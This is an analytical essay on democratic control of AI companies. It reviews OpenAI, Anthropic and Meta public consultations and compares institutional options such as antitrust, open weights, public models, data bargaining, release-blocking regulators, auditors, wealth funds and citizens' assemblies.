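OpenAI began in 2023 by giving $100,000 to each of ten teams to try out what its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* calls democratic processes for governing AI behaviour. The teams chose their own questions and participants. One used short video discussions, and another built a map of people's values. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that later pilots with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

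The largest exercise followed in August 2025. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with around a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their ranking.

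OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the model's earlier training, which used data on human preferences. The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers turned these disagreements into proposals and sent them to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change mostly clarified an existing rule on persuasive political writing. The Model Spec already allowed such writing in general, and the new wording made clear that this applied to any topic, politician or party as long as the text was for a broad audience, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary.

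OpenAI declined two requests that many participants supported, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. One was for ChatGPT to write political messages tailored to particular people or groups, which OpenAI rejected because of the danger of large-scale targeting. The refusal seems right, given how persuasive chatbots were in experiments. Participants had judged single answers, so they had no reason to consider a campaign sending out ten million of them.

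The other request was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work. Seven weeks later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow it. He defended the decision by saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By March 2026 the company was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that the announcement had come amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and that the retreat followed technical problems and a shift towards business customers. The company's circumstances had changed in those seven months, but there is no sign that the participants' views had.

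*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this work, is a public dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. The 2025 participants wrote some of the criteria themselves and rated them from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). Only the participant who wrote a criterion rated it, so nobody can tell how popular those ideas would have been. But outsiders can now examine the participants' answers and try other ways of combining them, which few company consultations allow.

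The researchers also tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of them new. When two answers to a request scored differently, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The result is modest partly because people often disagree about which answer is better.

### How an average can hide a strong objection

A shorter version of the CoVal data keeps at most four criteria for each request, chosen mainly for their high average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

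Suppose 100 people rate the rule "use plenty of emojis". Ninety are sighted and mildly like the rule, so they give it +3. Ten are blind and use software that reads every emoji aloud, so they give it −10. The average is (90 × 3 − 10 × 10)/100, or +1.7. A plain-text rule that everyone rated +1 would rank lower, even though nobody objects to it.

Anthropic's method of multiplying the groups' support could prevent this, but only if the objectors end up in a group of their own. Suppose the ten blind participants disagree with the emoji rule and the other 90 agree. If the blind participants are in one group and everyone else is in the other, the score is 1 × 0 = 0, and the rule fails. But the software formed groups from votes on all the statements, and blind people may vote like everyone else on most of them. If each of two groups of 50 included five blind participants, the score would be 0.9 ×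 0.9 = 0.81, above the cut-off of 0.723, and the rule would pass.

Organisers could catch the problem by looking separately at how disabled people, or any other group with a particular stake, voted. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. Those are good reasons, but the choice makes such objections harder to find.

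One CoVal request came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria that survived was that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A conservative religious parent who had sent that message would probably not accept this as the public's answer, and in some countries most of the public would agree with the parent.

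### Meta's community forums

Meta's trials gave people more time to think. In October 2023 the company paid for a deliberative poll on chatbots, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants met in small online groups and answered the same survey before and after, so the researchers could see how discussion had changed their views.

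Majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations and chatbots that seem human, as long as users know. Another forum in 2024, on AI agents that act for their users, included about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that most consultations leave out.

Meta said the results would inform its work, but particular product decisions are hard to trace to them. The main findings also suited Meta, which wanted to sell assistants with memories and personalities. A forum that told Meta to stop doing something profitable would be a better test of its commitment.

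### Whom the trials left out, and what they didn't ask

The main weakness of these samples is whom the organisers screened out, rather than how many people took part. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and recruiting ten times as many wouldn't bring in anyone the organisers had excluded. Anthropic's trial left out Americans who knew little about AI and everyone outside the United States, though Claude has users in many countries. OpenAI's left out people who don't read English, who are most of the world's population.

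The organisers mostly accept this. Huang and colleagues say their participants don't represent the will of the American public, let alone anyone else's. OpenAI calls its work an early experiment and lists selection bias among its limitations. It also acknowledges it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

A more serious problem is that these trials covered only how a model should answer. The companies still decided whether to build the next model, when to release it, what to charge and whether to work for the military. Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but if a participant in Anthropic's trial had written "slow down", no change to a chatbot's principles could have achieved that. Huang and colleagues warned that their work could do harm if it distracted people from the need for public input into companies' organisational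 and governance decisions.

Critics suspect that companies consult people mainly to look democratic. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and called consultation tokenism when nothing guarantees that those in charge will act on what people say. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people in and around commercial AI laboratories in 2023. They found that participation there was piecemeal and expensive, and gave participants no power to make decisions.

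In their defence, the organisers can point to what they published. Anthropic's brief on the trial, *Collective Constitutional AI*, admits that "a small number of AI developers" set most of the values in today's models and that the public has little opportunity to contribute. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the trial as a pilot of one method among several. OpenAI described popular requests it had turned down, which a company interested only in good publicity might have left out.

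This is a fair defence of the researchers, who seem to have wanted honest answers, but a weaker one of the companies, which gave up very little by adopting the changes. A company seeking publicity and a company sincerely interested in the public's views would both add a disability principle and clearer wording on political content. They would respond differently if the public asked for something that required them to give up a lot.

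### Advisory and binding input

| Trial | Who took part | Who chose the questions | What the company adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | The organisers set the subject; participants wrote most statements | One new principle for Claude |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Varied by team | Ten outside teams | Mainly ideas for later methods |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
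| OpenAI, January 2026 | The 2025 participants, and 297 new people for testing | OpenAI; participants could add criteria | Public data, with no promised rule change |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta and Stanford | Unclear |

None of the companies had committed in advance to follow what people told it, so all of this input was advisory. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can normally propose a change, staff from across the company approve the final text, and public feedback is one source of ideas. Many changes have come from such feedback. But OpenAI said in 2025 that changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users can't override, are the least likely to come from the public.

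Advisory input has advantages. A company can correct a mistake in the survey, reject a dangerous idea such as targeted political messages, and ask about subjects on which it would never give up the final say. OpenAI would probably have asked safer questions if its 2025 results had been binding.

A binding promise can also be nearly worthless if the conditions are too strict. In 2009 Facebook promised to follow users' votes on its policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 88% of some 669,000 voters opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users, so the vote needed around 300 million voters to be binding. The company treated the result as advice and made the changes.

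A small random sample avoids the turnout problem, because the organisers recruit and pay everyone who takes part. OpenAI could promise, for instance, to adopt any change to its default rules that 70% of such a sample supported after hearing the objections. Its executives could still refuse a change, but they would have to publish a specific safety reason and let the same people vote again.

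## What "people control the future" could mean as institutions: proposals and precedents

A company that promised to follow the votes of a random sample of the public would give people some control over its chatbot's default rules. Altman's statement that people should "deeply control the future" suggests much more. Its practical meaning depends on what people can do when they disagree with those in charge.

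A town might elect its water board and let residents collect signatures to put fluoride on the ballot. Residents could also vote down a new reservoir and vote out the board members who proposed it. If the board made a surplus, water bills would fall. Residents who changed their minds about fluoride could vote to stop adding it the next year, but they couldn't so easily recover a valley flooded for a reservoir.

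The same five powers can serve as tests for AI. Can people set the agenda by raising a question that those in charge have to answer? Can they refuse a decision before it takes effect? Can they remove whoever decides? Do they share the proceeds? Can they reverse a choice later? An institution that passes only one or two of these tests may still be worth having, especially if another passes the rest.

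### Splitting companies and making it easier to leave

Competition authorities can ask a court to stop a merger. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Authorities can also seek to separate a company's business lines, for example by asking a court to make a cloud company sell its AI laboratory or rent chips to outside developers on the same terms as to its own.

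Courts hesitate to go that far. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had earlier found that the company illegally monopolised search. He ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned certain exclusive deals, including deals for its Gemini app.

The American telephone system shows what separation can achieve. By the mid-twentieth century, AT&T owned most local telephone companies, the long-distance network and the factories that made the equipment. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly for free, and to stay out of other industries. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that the settlement led other companies, especially small and young ones, to build more inventions on those patents. The increase occurred only outside telecommunications, a market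 AT&T still controlled.

The government sued again in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to about half by the mid-1990s. The regional firms then began to merge, and by the end of 2006 all seven belonged to three companies.

AI differs from the telephone system in ways that make a break-up less promising. AT&T's local companies owned the only wire into most homes, so a court could see which part of the business held competitors back. A bank, by contrast, can already reach several AI models over the same internet connection. And if training costs leave room for only four developers, a break-up that creates a fifth won't keep it in business. The second Bell case also took more than nine years from lawsuit to break-up, which is longer than OpenAI had been releasing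 GPT models as of December 2026.

Equal terms for renting chips would avoid some of these problems, because a court wouldn't have to decide how many developers there should be. But the public would still take part only as customers, because officials would choose which mergers to challenge and the managers of each new company would answer to its shareholders.

Rights to switch supplier help customers more directly. Since 2018, European law has let people obtain the personal data they gave a company in a form that another company's software can read. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help business customers leave. As passed, it also bans switching charges from January 2027.

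Moving a chatbot's memory is harder than moving a phone number. The right to data portability covers what a user typed but not necessarily what the company inferred from it, and a new assistant may interpret old notes differently. Years of conversations also contain other people's secrets. A standard format for memories, which users could inspect and edit before sending, would solve much of this. Even with a perfect transfer, people could only choose among rules that companies had already written.

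### Open weights and publicly funded models

An open-weight model lets people opt out of a company's later decisions. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the #keep4o campaigners could have paid any cloud company to keep running it. Users of an open-weight model can also change its behaviour without asking the developer.

However, nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, want decentralised development that still takes safety seriously, and they reject the idea that the only choice is between a few powerful laboratories and unchecked open models. One way would be to test each model for specific dangers and publish it only once stronger defences exist. Another would be to make developers publish the weights of retired models that pass such tests. Both would leave the newest models with the companies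 for a while, but users would no longer lose an older model just because its developer had retired it.

Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* goes further and argues for community-controlled AI with open models and public funding. It cites farmers who share tool designs around the world and build the tools locally, and Wikipedia, which displaced Microsoft's encyclopedia Encarta. The comparison works better for sharing a model's design than for running the model, because a village workshop can build a plough from a shared drawing but can't make the 35 H100 chips needed just to hold Kimi K3 in memory.

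Governments can fund both AI models and the computers used to train them. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published its weights, training methods and code, and documented its training data, which cover more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. Swiss voters can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and an amendment could in principle require the state to fund such models or forbid it from doing so.

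Apertus is much smaller than the models it would have to replace. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. People with the hardest tasks will still pay Anthropic or OpenAI, but a public office can use Apertus for simpler ones without the risk that a supplier will raise the price or withdraw the version the office relies on. Researchers can also study how the training data affected its answers, which they can't do with a closed model.

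A government that owns a model could slant it, so public funding alone doesn't guarantee public control. Publishing the training materials makes a slant easier to find. An independent board and a ban on ministers changing the model's answers would also help, as similar safeguards do for public broadcasters.

Konwinski's research commons would aim closer to the frontier, letting university scientists do such research without a company's permission. Konwinski complains that Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently worsen its product's answers when users seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but the policy itself bothered Konwinski less than Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

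According to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026), Konwinski is spending $100 million of personal wealth on this through the nonprofit Laude Institute. At $3 an hour per chip, the full sum would rent about 3,800 H100 chips for a year, roughly 0.2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that those laboratories overlook.

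That seems plausible for research and much less so for products. Konwinski's essay describes the resources the commons would need but not who would choose its leaders. Scientists would gain access to frontier research, and other people would benefit from what the scientists published but have no vote over the research.

### Bargaining over data

AI developers also depend on data from people who write, photograph and do research. Vincent and colleagues propose that organisations representing journalists, scientists, artists or whole communities should bargain with developers over the use of their members' data. These organisations could ask for money, limits on what a developer does with the trained model, or regular reports.

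An invented example shows the case for bargaining together. Suppose 100 news publishers cover much the same events. If one withholds its archive, a developer's model loses only $1 million in value, because the other 99 fill the gap. If all 100 withhold their archives, it loses $1 billion. A publisher negotiating alone can't expect more than $1 million, while the group could ask for up to $10 million per publisher.

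But once 99 publishers have agreed to hold out, the last one can sell its archive for far more than $1 million, because it is the developer's only source of news. The group therefore needs a way to keep its members. It also needs legal permission, since competitors who agree on a price can break antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create safe harbours, which are rules stating in advance that certain kinds of joint bargaining are legal. US states may be able to provide some of this protection.

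So far, developers have paid groups of creators mainly after being sued. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a case over pirated copies it had downloaded. The settlement covered past copying and gave authors no say over Claude.

The buyer can also refuse the deal. When Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay for news, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI developer can also refuse because it has already trained on much of the old material and can generate more text with its own models. Sellers of new information are in a stronger position, because no model can work out last night's election result or the results of an unpublished experiment from old text.

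Vincent and colleagues doubt that other remedies would be enough alone. AI companies have the political influence to weaken regulation, and open models help less if the closed ones stay ahead or if only rich companies can profit from the open ones. Collective bargaining would share some of the proceeds directly and could let members vote out their negotiators, but people whose data nobody wants to buy would get neither benefit.

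### A regulator that can block a release

Governments already stop companies from selling untested medicines or aircraft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 that would do something similar for frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

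| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No approval needed, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval | The model must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
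| Use inside the company | Not the main focus | Not the main focus | Evaluators test before internal use too |
| Pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator can require limits on how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what many people told pollsters they wanted, because it could slow development. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

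None of the proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

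The power to block releases is useful only if there are enough capable people to test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one blueprint for such a regime, makes this point about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a thorough test takes one team six weeks. Testing them all would take 180 team-weeks of work a year, so the agency would need four teams to avoid delaying releases or approving them without thorough tests. It would need more teams to test models before internal use. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the tests faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

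The penalties also have to be large enough to matter. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At its November 2026 sales rate, OpenAI took in that much about every ten and a half minutes. An industry group objected to the same draft because its audits might expose trade secrets. A developer that could lose permission to release a model would have much more reason to cooperate than one facing a $1 million fine.

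Blocking a release doesn't help once a model is in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill described in Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That would make some decisions reversible, but the switch wouldn't work on copies of open weights on other people's machines. It would also do little good if hospitals and power companies depended on the model so heavily that nobody dared to use it.

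### When the regulator serves the industry

Railway regulation is the classic warning. In the 1880s American farmers complained that railways charged them more for short journeys than big shippers paid for long ones. Congress responded in 1887 by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency, and requiring rates to be "reasonable and just". The commission was weak at first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that it couldn't set rates, and Congress gave it that power only in 1906.

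In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that as the commission aged it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". From 1935 it also regulated trucking, where it limited new competitors and approved rates that truck companies had agreed among themselves. Congress deregulated most railway rates in 1980, and over the next few decades they fell by about 40% after inflation.

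This history applies only partly to AI. The commission mostly regulated prices, and a farmer could tell from a bill when a railway had overcharged. Few people outside an AI laboratory can tell whether its unreleased model is safe, so a regulator could more easily adopt the company's view without anyone noticing. The possible benefits of regulation also differ. After 1935, the main danger in railway regulation was that the regulator kept prices high. AI regulators who restricted new entrants might do that too, but they could also prevent a disaster that competition would not have prevented.

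AI companies have sometimes asked for regulation themselves, as Altman did when he proposed licences in 2023. A licence that cost $50 million to obtain would be a nuisance to OpenAI but would ruin a small start-up. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most small developers, at least until they got close to the frontier.

Testers may also hope to work for the companies they test, at several times their present salary. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could also grow too close to a developer's staff, because they would work beside them every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, partly addresses this risk by normally moving them after at most seven years.

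Having more than one regulator also helps. If a federal law overrides state laws, a company may need to win over only one agency. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had a narrower override, which according to the Foundation for American Innovation would have applied to new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws while letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

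None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The states have been the more active regulators so far. Developers can fairly complain that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, but a company that already meets the strictest state's rules has little extra to do for the others.

### When the government becomes the one in control

A regulator strong enough to stop OpenAI could also stop a company that had merely annoyed the president. A court found in August 2026 that the government had already unlawfully punished one AI company, Anthropic, for its views. Under the MONITOR Act, a future administration might not need a public ban to punish a company, because it could delay approving the company's next model.

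Who would direct such a system also matters. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of its Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates its AI policy. An intelligence chief knows a lot about foreign threats but works largely in secret, which makes it hard for voters to judge the results.

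Civilian nuclear power shows the risk of having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors under licence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile cheap energy with fears of accidents and the spread of weapons. Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. Critics accused the commission of playing down safety problems, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and moved licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

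All three AI proposals risk repeating the 1954 mistake, because the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business. A commerce secretary who had just praised an AI company's exports would find it awkward to block its next model. A separate agency would have a clearer duty, though it might be too restrictive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors for construction from 1979 until 2012. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand probably explain much of that, but the commission's critics also blame slow and expensive licensing.

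A reactor takes years to build and can't be copied, so the commission had time to deliberate. AI developers release new models every few months, and anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product. An AI regulator modelled on the commission would need to work much faster and do more to prevent theft.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose extending constitutional checks and balances to AI, so that people, the state and companies can each restrain the others. They also treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor that holds power itself. The checks can be useful even without treating AI systems this way. For instance, a law could let a regulator block a model for 60 days, but require the regulator to publish its reasons and persuade a judge before extending the block. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme presupposes a liberal democracy. In a country where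 judges obey the president, a legal power to block AI would add to the president's power.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

While Congress debates, the administration has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

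An auditor who starts in January 2027 could report more than a year before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect, even if Congress passed the act immediately. Auditors will also know things that outsiders can't find out, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it described.

However, each company is to hire its own auditor and can presumably choose a more agreeable one next time. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning about $50 million a year from it, more than half of it for non-audit work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors and limited the other services they could sell to companies they audit. A similar law for AI could have the government assign auditors, or let companies choose their auditors but not dismiss them over an unwelcome report.

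Even an honest auditor can't stop anything under a voluntary accord. The public gains only if the auditor's findings reach a regulator, a court or voters who can act on them. If the findings stay confidential between the company and the White House, the accord fails all five tests.

### A public share in ownership or profits

Public ownership could give people a share of the money from AI, which regulators can't do by refusing to approve a model. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says it is committed to working on an economic plan that considers public wealth funds. The best-known American fund of this kind is Alaska's, which has invested part of the state's oil income since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, including $1,000 in 2025.

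An AI fund would need to be very large to matter as much as Alaska's. If it owned 10% of a company that paid out $50 billion a year, it would receive $5 billion, or about $15 for each American. Stakes in several companies could eventually pay much more if those companies grew as fast as their founders hope. The dividend could also be cut, as Alaska's was in 2016, when the governor roughly halved it to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the decision.

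Owning shares doesn't always bring control either. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they could outvote even a fund that bought every ordinary share on the market. To gain control, the public would need a special share with the right to elect directors, such as the one Anthropic's trust holds. Citizens could elect the people who voted that share, or a legislature could appoint them for fixed terms.

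A government that earns money from AI companies has less reason to regulate them. For example, a rule that delayed a model by six months might also shrink the dividend just before an election. Norway's oil fund partly avoids this problem because it invests abroad and follows published ethical rules that exclude some companies. A government could also keep the fund separate from the regulator and have it hold a small stake in every large company, so that no single AI developer's profits mattered much. That would protect the regulator but give the public less influence over any one developer.

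### Citizens' assemblies whose conclusions bind

Most people will never sit on a board or testify to Congress, but they could be chosen for a citizens' assembly. Organizers pick perhaps 100 people at random, balance the group by age, sex and region, and pay them to spend several weekends hearing evidence and deciding what to recommend. An assembly on AI could recommend whether chatbots should be allowed to advertise to children, or how much evidence of safety a developer must provide before releasing a model.

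Company consultations have been only advisory, but citizens' assemblies have sometimes led to binding decisions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government put a change to voters, and 66% approved it in May 2018. British Columbia's assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

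In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 people would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He then rejected three of the 149 proposals, and the government weakened many others. In 2021 the assembly's members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

An assembly's conclusions bind an AI company only if somebody can enforce them. The company could commit to following them in its charter, or sign a contract that outsiders can enforce in court. A legislature could instead require the regulator to adopt any rule supported by, say, two-thirds of an assembly, unless the legislature voted it down within three months. No leading developer or government has done this for frontier AI.

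It's fair to ask why 100 strangers should decide for everyone else, who can't vote them out. Unlike the people who run Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, assembly members don't choose their successors. They also go home when they finish, so a company has little time to win them over. Organisers could still influence the result by choosing the expert speakers or asking a safe question. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of randomly chosen citizens has picked the topics for assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must respond to the results. A similar council for AI could ask an assembly to discuss the pace of development even if no company wanted to.

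### People in other countries and the Manchester Compact

Nearly everything above would give power to Americans, because most of the leading firms are American. Someone in Lagos who uses ChatGPT every day can't vote for California's attorney general or testify for the MONITOR Act.

Governments can block AI products from foreign companies. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to OpenAI training on their personal data. The European Union can also fine developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based, a share of their worldwide revenue. A poor country with few paying users has much less leverage, and its people may lose more from a ban than the company does.

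An international agreement could give such countries a say. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

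The compact is still a plan with no text, so there is nothing to enforce. The United States and China, both G20 members, compete fiercely over AI, and neither is likely to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings have shifted from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. But modest first steps can eventually lead to binding obligations. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957. The treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections came into force only in 1970.

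That system has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. It has also failed badly at times. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

AI models would be harder for inspectors to track than uranium, which is physical and leaves traces, because a copy of a model fits on a few hard drives. The sites where frontier models are trained would be easier to find, because training takes a huge data centre full of chips from very few manufacturers. Finding them would get harder once cheaper training let smaller sites produce dangerous models.

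The African Union joined the G20 in 2023, so Nigeria would have some voice in the compact, but Pakistan and Vietnam aren't G20 members. Governments also don't always represent their people. Chinese citizens, for example, can't vote out the officials who would sign for China. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world, and a similar assembly could draft questions for the compact. It would be just another consultation unless governments promised in advance to answer those questions.

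### OpenAI's statements and the five tests

OpenAI has written about democratic control more than most AI companies. The principles Altman published in April 2026 call for democratic decisions but don't name a process for making them. He said OpenAI might change the principles as it learned more, and promised to explain when, how and why. This lets the company reverse its choices without giving anyone else the same power.

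The June policy agenda is more specific. It asks Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and to build a system of independent assessors. That would be progress, but an evaluation doesn't give the government the right to block a model's release. OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, which would remove one of the places where voters have had some influence.

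*People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November OpenAI post by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they said they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control, and that society must decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

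OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a simple score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on perplexity alone could still leave a company free to make its model more dangerous, because better tools or further training can improve a model's ability to persuade or hack without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

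In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a company can't create a regulator by itself, and a shared limit would protect cautious developers from reckless ones. But none of OpenAI's three statements would let the public remove anyone or force a question onto the agenda. They come closest to sharing the proceeds when they mention wealth funds and free access to ChatGPT. Without waiting for Congress, OpenAI could do more, such as letting an assembly decide when to retire a popular model, or publishing the limit it would accept and naming an outsider with the power to enforce it.

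### The options side by side

The table describes each institution as its supporters intend it to work. "Through officials" means people have the power only if they can influence or replace whoever uses it for them.

| Option | Set the agenda | Refuse a decision | Remove those who decide | Share the proceeds | Reverse a choice later | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control and separation | Through officials | Mergers, through officials | No | Lower prices | Slowly, in court | In force; no break-up of an AI developer |
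| Right to switch | No | Each customer can leave | No | Lower prices | Each customer can return | Partly law in the EU |
| Open weights | Users can change their copies | Users can keep an old version | No | Free model, costly chips | Nobody can recall a release | Common, mostly behind the frontier |
| Public model (Apertus) | Yes, for Swiss voters | Its funding | Through elections | Free model | Its funding, but not released weights | Released in 2025 |
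| Research commons | Scientists can | No | Undecided | Published research | Undecided | $100 million from one founder |
| Data bargaining | Members can | Use of new data | Members can replace negotiators | Yes, for members | Hard after training | Proposed; a few settlements |
| Regulator with a veto | Through officials | Yes, through officials | Through elections | No | Yes, except for copied weights | Three proposals, none law |
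| Accord auditors | No | No | No | No | No | Due by 31 December |
| Public share | Only with votes | Only with special votes | Only with the right to elect directors | Yes | Only with votes | Under discussion |
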